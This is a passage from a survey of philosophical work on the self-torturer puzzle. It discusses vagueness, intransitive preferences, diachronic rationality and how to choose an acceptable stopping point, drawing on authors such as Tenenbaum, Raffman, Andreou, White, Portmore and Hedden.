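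On the epistemic account of vagueness, one setting is the best and the self-torturer doesn't know which. Elson treats this as an ordinary case of acting in ignorance, but according to orthodox theory, people in ignorance should maximise expected utility. If she thinks the two growth rates are equally likely, setting 9 has the highest expected utility, just ahead of 10, so stopping there is her best bet and isn't arbitrary. Her stopping point is arbitrary only if several settings tie for the highest expected utility, or if she has no exact probabilities.

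### When the set-up implies the tolerance principle

Elson's conclusion depends on the claim that tolerance principles are false, as he acknowledges. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, argues that denying these principles does not help with the case as Quinn described it. In an ordinary sorites, the tolerance principle is a separate premise, which a person can reject while keeping everything else. In Quinn's case, the principle follows from the description, because neighbouring settings feel exactly the same and the self-torturer cares only about money and how she feels. The higher of two neighbouring settings must therefore always be better. Asgeirsson adds that this argument would survive even the radical solution of weakening the rules of logic so that many valid steps need not add up to a valid argument.

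Elson largely agrees about the danger. He sets imperceptible steps aside and assumes that each setting is slightly but noticeably more painful than the last. He finds it hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000 if the steps really were imperceptible, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. Anyone defending orthodox theory against Quinn's own case has to show that the steps cannot all be imperceptible.

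### Can every step be too small to feel?

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) proposed a test in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders during the trial period. She describes each one in terms such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and afterwards receives a record of how often she used each description. Settings 0 and 1,000 will have very different records, so some neighbouring settings must have slightly different ones. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, she calls one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time. For the next setting, the figures are 96 and 4 per cent. She can't feel this difference by comparing the two settings directly, but Arntzenius and McCarthy think it would be unreasonable of her to ignore it.

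Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the record measures what she cares about. She may care only about how she feels now, and the words she would use at other times do not show that she feels any difference now. But she has to live with the setting for the rest of her life. If the record reflects how often she will be in moderate pain, an extra 0.3 per cent over forty years adds about 44 days of it. She might reasonably care about that even if she never notices the change.

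*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) explains how two settings can feel different even if a person comparing them directly finds no difference. What she feels at one setting may depend on the setting she has just left. Suppose that setting 750 causes "very great pain" 49 per cent of the time when she comes to it from 0, and setting 751 does so 51 per cent of the time. If she switches back and forth between the two, both may cause it exactly half the time, and she will find no difference. She could also misremember two similar feelings as the same. In either case, what she feels can still change as she moves up the dial. If she felt no discomfort at 0 and every setting felt the same as the one before, she would feel none at 1,000.

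This doesn't require her to detect every difference, however small. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a meter that shows voltage only in whole kilovolts. Nearly every small increase leaves the reading unchanged, but as the voltage rises, some small increase will change it from 0 to 1.

Quinn wanted steps so small that she could not detect them even indirectly, by comparing both settings with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman defend the puzzle but show that such steps are impossible. Suppose she cannot tell setting 1 from setting 2, and cannot tell 2 from 3 even by comparing both with 1. Then she cannot tell 1 from 3 either, because if she could, that comparison would reveal the difference between 2 and 3. Repeating this reasoning across all the settings implies that she cannot tell 0 from 1,000.

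Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on reports of experience or a theory of vagueness. In his example, a victim is attached to a machine with levels from 0 (no pain) to 1,000 (agony). In one lottery, somebody draws a random number from 0 to 999 and the victim receives that level. In the other, he receives one level more than the number drawn. If no single step makes him worse off, moving him to the second lottery leaves him no worse off whatever number is drawn, so the second lottery should be no worse for him. But both lotteries give him the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the second replaces a one in 1,000 chance of no pain with a one in 1,000 chance of agony. The second is clearly worse, so some step must make him worse off.

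Someone could resist this argument by denying that a change is permissible whenever it leaves the victim no worse off on every draw. That principle would be hard to give up, and nobody in this debate needs to reject it for the puzzle to remain. The payments are tempting only because each step can be too small to notice in a direct comparison. Some steps must still do harm, but it doesn't follow that any single step does $10,000 worth of it.

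### From some harm to too much harm

Richard Yetter Chappell, in the blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), argues that this follows too. Suppose a hundred payments are not worth the hundred equal increases in pain that come with them. On average, then, an increase does more harm than a payment does good. The first few trades may be worth taking, because money matters more to someone who has little of it. But then the later trades must be worse than average, so the hundredth is not worth taking, even on its own.

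Tenenbaum and Raffman argued against Arntzenius and McCarthy that, with large enough payments, money might lose its value so slowly that the self-torturer would want to return it all and go back to 0 before she reached a step not worth taking. This can't happen if each setting has a utility, because her utility at any setting equals her utility at 0 plus the gains and losses of all the steps in between. If it is lower than at 0, at least one of those steps was a loss. Larger payments can only move that step further up the dial.

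Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore deny that any set of utilities represents what she cares about. In their view, money can compensate her for pain only up to a vague threshold. Chappell finds such a threshold absurd. If it takes 20 increases in pain to reach the borderline of a "relatively pain-free life", and the borderline extends over another five, a person who cared about the threshold might rather go from 0 to 19 than from 19 to 25, although the first change adds more than three times as much pain. Chappell replies in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* that people care about how much pain they are in, not which phrase describes it. *Do we have Vague Projects* makes the same point about the cairn. The shepherd wants something that will guide him, and a given pile of stones either will or won't.

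A version of Elga's lotteries raises a further problem for the self-torturer's preferences. The first lottery picks a setting from 0 to 999 at random, and the second gives her the setting one higher. Each setting comes with the money she would have earned by reaching it. If she prefers every setting to the one before, she prefers the second lottery's result whatever number comes up. Yet the second lottery only replaces a chance of setting 0 with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which she likes far less. To keep her preferences, she must either reject an option that she prefers on every draw or care about something besides the chances of the outcomes.

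If her preferences are mistaken, it would help to know why they seem so natural. Voorhoeve and Binmore blame a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. When people compare two options that differ in several ways, they ignore any respect in which the options are similar and decide by the rest. In an example adapted from Tversky, an employer gives three applicants these scores:

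| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer ignores differences of one point. When two candidates differ by more than that in both intelligence and experience, the employer chooses the more intelligent one. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer prefers X for the greater experience, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ noticeably in both respects, so the employer prefers Z for the greater intelligence, and the preferences form a loop. The self-torturer's preferences form a loop in the same way. She treats neighbouring levels of pain as equal and looks only at the money, but when she compares 0 with 1,000, she chooses on the basis of the pain she ignored at each step.

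The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, so Voorhoeve and Binmore do not call it irrational in general. But they think a person should abandon it in a series of choices designed to exploit it. They suggest comparing each setting with a distant one. The self-torturer might ask how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11. If the answer is $60,000, and she would pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749, then setting 11 is better than 749. If she puts a dollar value on every setting this way, her preferences cannot run in a loop.

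Tversky's subjects usually agreed that they had made a mistake once somebody showed them the loop. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that people who understand the self-torturer's problem do not react like this, or at least do not know which preference to revise. They also doubt that a shortcut could be misleading her. A shortcut can give the wrong answer only if there is a right one, and her preferences are supposed to determine how much pain is worth how much money, not to estimate it. This reply is persuasive about neighbouring settings, where she may have no exact figure to discover, but less so about settings far apart. She can tell that setting 11 is better than setting 749, and she needs only judgments of that kind to see that she should stop well before the end.

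### The smoker who quits

Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking case is meant to challenge all these replies. If smoke does cumulative damage, a smoker can have a tipping point at any number of cigarettes, just as the self-torturer can have one at any setting. But when every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk and gives the same pleasure, there is no vague boundary to find and no hidden fact about the smoker's pain.

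Calculated before a smoker starts, the risk that each further cigarette adds never rises. The first adds a one in 100,000 risk of cancer. If she smokes twenty a day, a cigarette adds only one in 200,000 after nine and a half years, and about one in 1.9 million after forty, because an earlier cigarette is increasingly likely to have caused the cancer already. If she hasn't yet developed a cancer-causing mutation, the risk from the next cigarette is still one in 100,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that the case for smoking can only get stronger as she goes on. Under orthodox theory, therefore, she has no tipping point and should smoke either every cigarette or none.

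Smoking at this rate for forty years comes to about 292,000 cigarettes. Suppose she thinks their total pleasure is not worth their combined 95 per cent risk of cancer. Then the pleasure of one cigarette must be worth less than about 1/309,000 of the harm of cancer. But the expected harm of the first cigarette is 1/100,000 of the harm of cancer, more than three times as much. By Chappell's reasoning, she should not smoke even one.

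If this verdict seems too strict, that may be partly because real smokers enjoy some cigarettes much more than others. Orthodox theory can allow a person to smoke only the best ones, or to drive slightly too fast only when she is late for an important meeting. Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of a parent who skips the child's car seat for a short trip may even favour the strict verdict, since many people would say the parent should never do it.

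If smoking a few identical cigarettes is nonetheless rational, vagueness cannot explain why. It may be vague whether the pleasure of a cigarette outweighs the risk, but on every exact way of settling this, the smoker should smoke all the cigarettes or none. Smoking a few and then quitting is never best, so the smoker has no borderline zone in which to pick a stopping point. The case is a problem for orthodox theory, but it isn't a practical sorites. The self-torturer, whose pain builds up from one setting to the next, may still face a practical sorites. Tenenbaum and Raffman would prefer a single solution to both puzzles. Offering one is an advantage of their account, but it does not show that the puzzles have the same source.

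### Exact preferences that nothing determines

Even someone who thinks that rationality requires complete and transitive preferences can accept an arbitrary stopping point. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have such preferences, but denies that there must be one particular set they ought to have. She regards the self-torturer as an especially clear example of how a vague desire can lead to a loop. To get rid of the loop, the self-torturer must at some point prefer the lower of two neighbouring settings. Her desires may not determine where, so she may have to choose the point arbitrarily. The self-torturer can keep her vague desires and adopt exact preferences only for the purpose of choosing.

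Thoma's argument also limits what Chappell's can show, because desires that come in exact degrees can still leave a choice unsettled. Someone looking for a flat may want more space and a shorter commute, and be able to measure both exactly, without having a settled view about how many extra square metres are worth ten more minutes of travel. The self-torturer may likewise want less pain and more money, with no vague threshold for either, and still have no exact rate for trading one against the other. Chappell allows for this kind of rough comparison, which is enough to leave the best setting indeterminate.

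Thoma applies the point to economists who try to work out what inconsistent people would choose if they were rational and treat the result as a measure of those people's welfare. If several sets of exact preferences fit a person equally well, an economist who selects one adds something that the person's own attitudes do not contain. An adviser who told the self-torturer that she should have stopped at 301 rather than 300 would make the same mistake. Her welfare may remain indeterminate even after she has chosen, because she may have settled on an exact preference without making her desires any more exact.

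The philosopher Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory of how to act in such a case. His example involves an imaginary machine, the Cabinet. A man called Alpha goes in and a man called Omega comes out, but there is no fact about whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers to take money that he could spend on a party and to give Omega a fortune later. The result in utils depends on whether Alpha is Omega:

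| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha has no probabilities for whether he will survive, so he cannot compare his options by their average value. If a fair coin were to decide his survival, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits any option that is best on at least one exact way of settling whether Alpha survives. Under this rule, Alpha may invest or refuse. Williams adds that Alpha should choose between the two at random, with an option more likely to be chosen if it is best on a larger share of the exact ways of settling the matter.

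This also helps to explain why each payment looks worth taking. Suppose the self-torturer's best setting could be anywhere from 200 to 400. Any given setting in that range is best on only about one in 200 exact versions of her goal. If she picks a version at random each time and judges by it, she will almost always deny that the present setting is the best one. But she will never deny that there is a best setting, because there is one on every version. Williams gives this explanation for the steps of an ordinary sorites. Applied to the dial, it gives a reason why the tolerance principle is so tempting, which Elson's critic had asked for.

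However, a series of free choices can go wrong. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to permit it. Alpha would then have 5 utils or −95, and either way he would be worse off than if he had refused at the outset. Williams's solution is that earlier choices limit later ones. Once Alpha has invested, he may no longer act on the versions that recommended refusing.

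Under this rule, the self-torturer cannot drift to the end of the dial. Suppose the best setting is somewhere from 8 to 14, and each of these seven settings is best on an equal share of the exact versions of her preferences. At 8, stopping is best on one version in seven, so she has a one in seven chance of stopping. If she goes on, she drops that version, and at 9 stopping is best on one of the remaining six. Overall, she is equally likely to stop at each of the seven settings, and she never goes past 14. But she can rely on this only if the range has an exact upper end. At 14 she would have to refuse the next payment, just as a commuter who has passed six shops must buy milk at the seventh. If it is also vague which exact versions fit her preferences, she has no definite list to choose from, and she can ask the same question about 14 that she asked about every other setting.

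## Can a series of choices be irrational when no single choice is?

Nearly everyone agrees that a self-torturer who takes all thousand payments has acted irrationally, but it is hard to identify a payment he should have refused. This is hardest with White's drifter, whom Portmore calls Moros. The drifter makes no plan and trusts himself to stop in time, but never does.

White argues that Moros's main irrationality lies in taking payment after payment, not in failing to make a plan. If Moros is right about himself and stops at a sensible setting, still without a plan, he has avoided the main kind of irrationality. He may deserve some criticism for being so casual, though White finds it hard to say what the criticism would be. Philosophers disagree about whether this irrationality belongs to particular weeks or only to the series.

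### Actions that take time

Tenenbaum's answer comes from the Extended Theory of Rationality, which he set out in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). Decision theory starts from a person's preferences at a moment and ends with a choice at that moment, whereas in Tenenbaum's theory reasoning starts and ends with actions that take time. For example, someone who is making a cake reasons from that action to making the batter, which is a means to it.

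The theory has two basic principles. The first, a version of the instrumental principle, requires someone who pursues an end to pursue means that are together sufficient for it. The second forbids pursuing ends that one knows to be incompatible, and Tenenbaum argues that it follows from the first. Neither restricts what people may care about. If Tenenbaum wants to put up a monument to Jakob Fries in his backyard, instrumental rationality concerns only how coherently and efficiently he does it.

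Tenenbaum illustrates how his view differs from decision theory with a subway ride to work, during which he lets his mind wander until his stop. At each moment he could have graded a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or moved to a slightly better seat. If rationality required choosing the best option at every moment, he would probably have fallen short many times. Decision theorists can excuse him by saying that people with limited minds should not try to weigh every option. Tenenbaum thinks he needs no excuse, because he was travelling to work and did so perfectly well.

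Most actions that take time also have gaps in them. While Tenenbaum is baking his cake, he turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat and listening to the radio don't help make the cake, but he is still baking it while he does them. Baking the cake also limits what he can do in the gaps. He can't listen to the radio for too long, and if a friend calls to ask for help with moving house, he has to say no.

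There is no exact last moment for turning it off, because nothing settles exactly how tasty the cake must be or how soon it must be ready. He is permitted to turn it off while he would still rather listen, since otherwise he would never finish the cake. But he could leave this permission unused all evening and end up with no cake, so he must also use it at some point. Tenenbaum argues that any stricter demand would require more than sufficient means to the cake, and that any weaker one would make it impossible to pursue an indeterminate end.

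### No last moment

Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. For example, the average height of a class supervenes on the heights of its members. Under Tenenbaum's nonsupervenience thesis, a person's rationality over a period does not supervene on their rationality at each moment in it. One baker might turn off the radio after ten minutes, while another leaves it on until the eggs are ruined. Neither makes a choice that is irrational at the time, but only the first is rational over the whole evening.

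Other philosophers, such as Michael Bratman, hold that a person's earlier intentions can affect what it is rational to do now. Tenenbaum's claim is about the whole period over which someone acts. If he was writing a book from 2010 to 2020, whether he did so rationally depends on what he was doing throughout those ten years. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at a single time. The requirement to turn off the radio at some time or other is an example.

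The inference from "no exact last moment" to "no wrong moment" is open to question. A tadpole becomes a frog even though there is no exact moment at which it does. A supervaluationist would say that some moment was the last at which turning off the radio would have saved the cake, although this isn't true of any particular moment. On this view, the second baker would have made a wrong choice when he let his last chance go, but there would be no fact about when that was.

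Tenenbaum can reply, as he and Raffman did about the dial, that a limit nobody can locate doesn't make a choice unreasonable. But a baker who believes in a hidden deadline should consider the growing risk of missing it, which at some point may outweigh another minute of music. This objection doesn't apply to Tenenbaum and Raffman's identical cigarettes, where the risk never grows and there is no deadline.

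### Did Moros fail to take the means?

Tenenbaum's verdict on the whole series rests on the claim that people are irrational if they knowingly fail to pursue any sufficient means to an end they are pursuing. Brunero (2023) offers a counterexample in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead, she lobbies the dean's advisory committee and writes a detailed request, without being sure this will succeed. She is knowingly passing up the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she seems perfectly rational.

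Tenenbaum would say that Patty's end is only to try to get the hire, and that lobbying is enough to count as trying. Brunero replies that this excuses too much. Suppose Patty could get the hire by collecting some paperwork from the mathematics building, but she has an irrational fear of going there and tries something else instead. As in the first case, she is unwilling to use the sure means and tries another, yet here she does seem irrational.

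Moros differs from Patty in both cases. He knows that he can avoid agony by refusing to turn the dial further, and he has no moral objection to refusing. Even if Tenenbaum has to qualify his principle, it will probably still apply to Moros.

A self-torturer could more easily avoid the charge of irrationality by changing her goal. Tenenbaum describes two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a deadly rabbit is in their way. Sticker keeps his goal but never dares to go past the rabbit, so he fails to take the means to it. Shifter gives up the goal as soon as she hears about the rabbit, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she still has. In the same way, a self-torturer could lower her standard for a "relatively pain-free" life a little each week and never fall below it.

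Tenenbaum says that Shifter's cowardice is an instrumental vice, because it limits which ends she can pursue, but that she does not act irrationally. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, finds this unsatisfying because people who keep lowering their standards seem to be failing at instrumental rationality, and the principles of Tenenbaum's theory don't explain why. Moros has not lowered his standards far enough to escape the theory's criticism, since he ends up wishing he had never agreed to wear the device. But the theory would give little basis for criticizing him if he had talked himself into not minding.

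Paul also asks how anyone avoids having too many lapses if no single lapse is a fault. Tenenbaum credits a virtue he calls practical judgment, the capacity to pursue an indeterminate end over time without instructions about when to act. Paul suspects that this names the pattern of behaviour without explaining what produces it. She suggests that people may do best if they treat every lapse as a mistake, even if this is "overkill". If she is right, Moros would have done better to believe that he had chosen wrongly, even if Tenenbaum is correct that he had not.

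### What a person is doing at a moment

Andreou accepts nonsupervenience but doubts that Moros was rational at every moment. She distinguishes what people complete in a moment from what they are doing at that moment. Someone who has just turned on the oven is making a cake, even if the kitchen then burns down and the cake is never finished. Likewise, an author who keeps putting off her book may complete only a little harmless browsing this afternoon, but she may also be frittering away her life. If she is, and this is incompatible with her ends, she is irrational this afternoon.

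Andreou suggests that there may be moments like this whenever someone fails at a long project, unless the failure is an accident. The author doesn't have to want to waste her life, or be happy about it, to be accountable for it. But Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum that the author's afternoon is irrational because of the longer activity it belongs to, and that the afternoon's irrationality is not what makes her life go wrong.

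Tenenbaum replies that some actions can't be in progress unless the agent eventually completes them. A man can be crossing the street even if he never reaches the other side, but he was not killing someone, except metaphorically, if that person survived. Tenenbaum thinks frittering away a life is like killing in this respect. If the author pulls herself together next year, she was not frittering away her life this year. Nothing this afternoon settles whether she will, so she can't be accountable this afternoon for frittering away her life.

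Andreou describes the same activity differently. If an author had a brush with death and went on to great achievements, it would still be true that she had been frittering away her life until then. Ordinary usage gives this some support, since people say things like "he was ruining his health until he quit smoking" about someone whose health was never ruined. Andreou also thinks that what someone is doing depends partly on their dispositions and capacities. The author already has these this afternoon, including any disposition to carry on like this unless something unexpected happens.

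On this view, two self-torturers at setting 150 could take the same payment for the same reason, and only one might be irrational, because only one is disposed to keep going. Tenenbaum says he could accept Andreou's weaker version of nonsupervenience without much damage to his theory. That seems right, since Tenenbaum and Andreou both explain what is wrong with Moros by pointing to what he does over many weeks.

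### A plan that nobody made

White complains that Tenenbaum and Raffman leave it unclear how the self-torturer should apply their principle to the decision in front of her. He proposes that she choose as if she had had a plan all along. She may take a step only if it could have belonged to a plan that would have been reasonable at the outset. She therefore has to compare a setting with every lower one, including 0, and not only with the one she is on. White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson to work out which plans are reasonable.

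He calls the general version the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. It has five conditions:

- (a) At some earlier time, you knew enough to make a plan for a period that includes the present choice.
- (b) Some of the plans you could have made then would have been unreasonable, given the alternatives.
- (c) You knew that (a) and (b) were true, or should have known.
- (d) Among the plans you can still carry out, every one that includes the action you are considering would have been unreasonable, and at least one that excludes it would have been reasonable.
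- (e) No relevant circumstances have changed in a way that you could not reasonably have foreseen.

The rule prohibits the action if all five conditions hold. If its results differ for different periods, the result for the longest period takes priority.

The rule rarely makes a difference in everyday life. White could not have planned last week how much time to spend on email today, so condition (a) fails. When he decides whether to make coffee before walking the dog, his reasons are the same as they would have been the night before, so he can ignore the rule. The self-torturer's position is unusual because at the outset she can see that 300 is much better than 800, but when she reaches 799 she compares 800 only with 799. The rule is also compatible with Non-Segmentation. If 799 and 800 had been her only options, it would have been reasonable to plan on 800.

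White anticipates the objection that this is the sunk cost fallacy. The self-torturer can't return to 0, so it seems odd for her to keep comparing her options with it. He answers with an example in which you have promised to buy milk on the way home. If the shop on your route closes early, you need not go far out of your way to find another. But if you missed it because you went for a beer, you should walk to the late-night market. You did nothing wrong by going for the beer, and in other circumstances the long walk would have excused you. But you can't defend the whole course of action, going for a beer and then using the inconvenience as an excuse.

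In White's view, the self-torturer is likewise responsible for the whole advance from 0 to 400, not only for the step from 399, even if she never intended the whole advance, because she knew from the start that some ways of proceeding would be crazy. The comparison is imperfect, because the promise gives another person a claim on you and the self-torturer has made no promise. Portmore raises a related objection. Suppose she is at 900 and doesn't care whether her next step fits a plan she could have made long ago. If rationality only requires her to satisfy her preferences, it is unclear why that plan should matter.

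### A better option that she need not take

Portmore accepts that taking the next payment always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than refusing it, but denies that she ought always to take it. In a December 2018 draft, Portmore gives three reasons why an action may not be what someone ought to do: she may have no control over whether she does it, it may rule out something better, or she may be able to do it only by responding inappropriately to her reasons.

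The third reason is the controversial one. Portmore argues that adults have obligations, and very young children do not, because adults can respond appropriately to reasons. It would make no sense for someone to have an obligation that she could meet only by misusing this capacity. Suppose that a daily multivitamin lengthens people's lives, and that I would benefit from believing so. But all I know is that people who take one tend to live longer, so I could form the belief only by mistaking correlation for causation. Although the belief might be good for me, it is not true that I ought to form it.

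Suppose the self-torturer has resolved to stop at 50 because she expects the next payment to tempt her. To take that payment deliberately, she would have to reconsider her resolution in response to the temptation it was meant to defeat. Portmore considers this an inappropriate response to her reasons, so taking the payment can't be what she ought to do.

Moros has no resolution to reconsider, so Portmore needs a further requirement. A self-torturer must resolve to stop at a suitable setting once going on without a resolution would risk taking her past all the suitable settings. A setting is suitable if she definitely prefers stopping there both to staying at 0 and to going to 1,000. If she fails to make the resolution in time, she should not advance further. Someone who sets out with only a vague intention to stop early, and does stop early, has done nothing wrong.

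But Portmore's objection to White also applies here. By 900, Moros's failure to make a resolution is long past, and he may no longer care about it. He would still rather stop at 901 than at 900. Portmore's argument explains why someone who has made a resolution might have to keep it, but if only preferences matter, it does not explain why an old failure to make one should count against the next payment.

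### Only the present counts

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that a person's past can bear directly on what is rational now. The view consists of two claims. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. The past can still matter through its effects on your present state of mind, such as your memories.

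Hedden describes a physicist called Frank, who changes his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a conference full of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden thinks this is only because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. In his view, the physicists ought to agree too if they all had the same evidence. Many people would instead conclude that Frank has a special duty to agree with himself.

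That paper is about belief, but Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* applies the view to rationality in general. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* quotes the view's first claim as "All requirements of rationality are synchronic". The claim is surprising when applied to action. A review of *Reasons without Persons*, describing the view that Hedden opposes, points out that pursuing a goal such as a bachelor's degree takes time, so it seems that a theory of rationality must look beyond the present.

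Hedden's strongest argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But we can know what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because that depends only on the evidence she now has. Hedden concludes that requirements of rationality should not depend on who is identical with whom. A second argument, for Synchronicity, is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state.

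The first argument is strong when applied to the dial. Suppose the duplicate arrives in Los Angeles wearing the device at setting 400, with the woman's memories, money and preferences. It would be odd if, before deciding about the next payment, she had to find out whether she was really the person who took the first 400. This is awkward for White, who holds the self-torturer responsible for everything she has done since setting 0.

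It counts less against Tenenbaum, who agrees that earlier payments don't make any later payment wrong and whose requirement applies to the whole period. But Hedden rejects that kind of requirement too, even one that forbids only a certain pattern over time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden considers allowing requirements on extended processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from requirements at single times. Tenenbaum's requirement can't be derived this way, because a person can break it without going wrong at any single time.

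### Which payment should Moros have refused?

Suppose that the reasonable stopping points run from 200 to 400. The five views then give different accounts of what Moros did wrong by going to 1,000:

| View | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Tenenbaum | Taking all the payments, but no particular one |
| Andreou | No payment taken by itself, though he was probably irrational in some weeks because of what he was in the middle of doing |
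| White | The payment that took him from 400 to 401, and possibly later ones |
| Portmore | Failing to resolve to stop when he needed to, and every payment he took after that |
| Hedden | No payment because of earlier ones, and at most a fault in his state of mind in a given week |

White's view of the later payments is unclear. His first statement of the rule for the dial is that Moros may take a step only if it could have belonged to a reasonable plan, which rules out every step above 400. But condition (d) of the general rule applies only if Moros can still carry out some reasonable plan. At 401 he can't, because he has passed all the reasonable stopping points.

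White suggests that someone in this position should choose the least unreasonable plan that remains. For example, if you get a reward only for doing a pointless task on both Saturday and Sunday, and you have already missed Saturday, you should not do it on Sunday. But White doubts that anyone could say whether planning to stop at 998 is more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999. He says that in such cases the plans available at the outset no longer matter, though the rule might apply from some later starting point. That could be too lenient on Moros. If he starts afresh at 500, he might reasonably plan to go on to 520, since he would earn another $200,000 for what may be only a small increase in pain.

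White and Portmore also have to say when Moros first chooses wrongly, although the range of reasonable stopping points has no exact upper end. They could say that it is vague which payment was the first wrong one, just as it is vague which grain completes a heap. They could still claim that he made a wrong choice at some payment, but they would lose the advantage of giving him an exact instruction.

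Andreou's view has a different problem with the beginning of the series. If Moros is disposed to go all the way, he may already be on his way to ruin in the first week. Portmore objects to an earlier version of the view on these grounds. Suppose that 50 is the only suitable stopping point, and that Moros could reach it and stop if he resolved to, although he won't. He ought to advance to 50 with that resolution, so he ought to take the first payment. If he also ought to refuse it because he will go too far, he can't meet both obligations. Andreou later suggests that he is irrational only at some moments, which need not include the first week.

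Moros's evidence can explain why he did worse than the self-torturer who stops at 300. A follower of Hedden could instead blame Moros for having preferences that run in a loop, but he has those preferences before he takes any payment, and so does the self-torturer. After 700 weeks of expecting to stop soon, Moros has good reason to predict that he won't, just as he would predict it of anyone else with that record. If he can decide now to stay at 700 for good, he should compare 700 with where he is likely to end up, near 1,000, and refuse the payment. Taking it is then irrational in that particular week, and his past matters only as evidence about what he will do next. The argument doesn't work if refusing once would merely delay him until the following week's offer.

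## Which stopping points are acceptable, and how can one be picked?

Earlier examples assumed that the acceptable settings run from 200 to 400. A theory needs a test for which settings are acceptable, and the usual tests fail on the self-torturer's dial. The most familiar test rules out an option if the agent prefers another available one. It rules out 300 because she prefers 301, and 1,000 because she prefers 0, so no setting passes. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, points out that standard theories can't guide anyone in cases like this because they make every option impermissible.

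A more lenient test has the opposite fault of ruling nothing out. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Thomas Schwartz's 1972 proposal that the agent choose from the smallest set of options such that she prefers nothing outside the set to anything inside it. If 300 is in the set, 301 must be too, because she prefers it to 300, and the same reasoning adds every setting up to 1,000. She prefers 0 to 1,000, so 0 must also be in the set, followed by 1, 2 and all the rest. The set therefore contains every setting on the dial, and the rule permits her to end in agony.

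### Satisfactory or great?

Tenenbaum's test is whether a setting is good enough for each of the self-torturer's ends. In his replies to critics, he explains how a person can sort the ways of achieving one end into categories. A meal at his local taqueria is pretty good, and he has heard that a meal at Geranium, a restaurant in Copenhagen, is superb. If he can't afford the meal in Copenhagen as well as a new car and a very comfortable retirement, he can settle for an excellent meal near home, or for a moderately comfortable retirement. The self-torturer can revise her ends for money and comfort in the same way.

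Andreou objects that "good enough" is too low a standard when something much better is available. Suppose the self-torturer stays at setting 0, which she considers satisfactory, although she thinks her life would be great at setting 20. Staying at 0 seems irrational, even though 20 is not the best setting either.

Tenenbaum can explain some cases of this kind. He says if he is about to buy a pretty good car and finds an excellent one at the same price, he must buy the excellent one, because it serves one of his ends better and the others no worse. If setting 20 is no more painful than setting 0, then by the same reasoning the self-torturer must go to 20. But if 20 hurts a little, going there serves one end better and the other worse. On Tenenbaum's account, someone who has settled for a little money and no pain may then stay at 0. Andreou would still call her irrational if she thinks that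 20 would be great.

Andreou's own test depends on a distinction between two kinds of judgment. *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (Andreou 2023), a chapter of her book *Choosing Well*, uses this distinction to explain why the self-torturer should show restraint. A relational judgment ranks one option against another, as when the self-torturer prefers setting 301 to setting 300. A categorial judgment places an option in a category such as "terrible", "satisfactory" or "great". Her categorial judgments need not form a loop even though her rankings do. Low settings might be bad or satisfactory, higher ones good or great, and those beyond them satisfactory, then bad, and finally terrible.

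Under Andreou's rule, an option that has nothing ranked above it can be acceptable. If every option has another ranked above it, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest available category. The categories apply to each option as a whole, and Andreou assumes there are finitely many. The self-torturer can therefore reach the top category even though no setting is top-ranked. For example, she prefers setting 301 to setting 300, but both may be great.

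Which options are acceptable depends on what is available. If her only options were bad and terrible, a bad one would be acceptable. A merely satisfactory option would not be acceptable if she also had good ones. In *Empowering Rationality*, Andreou (2020) defends a more general view that fits this rule: a person can sometimes choose one of two options for a good reason that does not depend on how the two compare. For example, the fact that 300 is great would be a good reason to choose it, even though 301 is slightly preferable.

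### Do the categories add anything?

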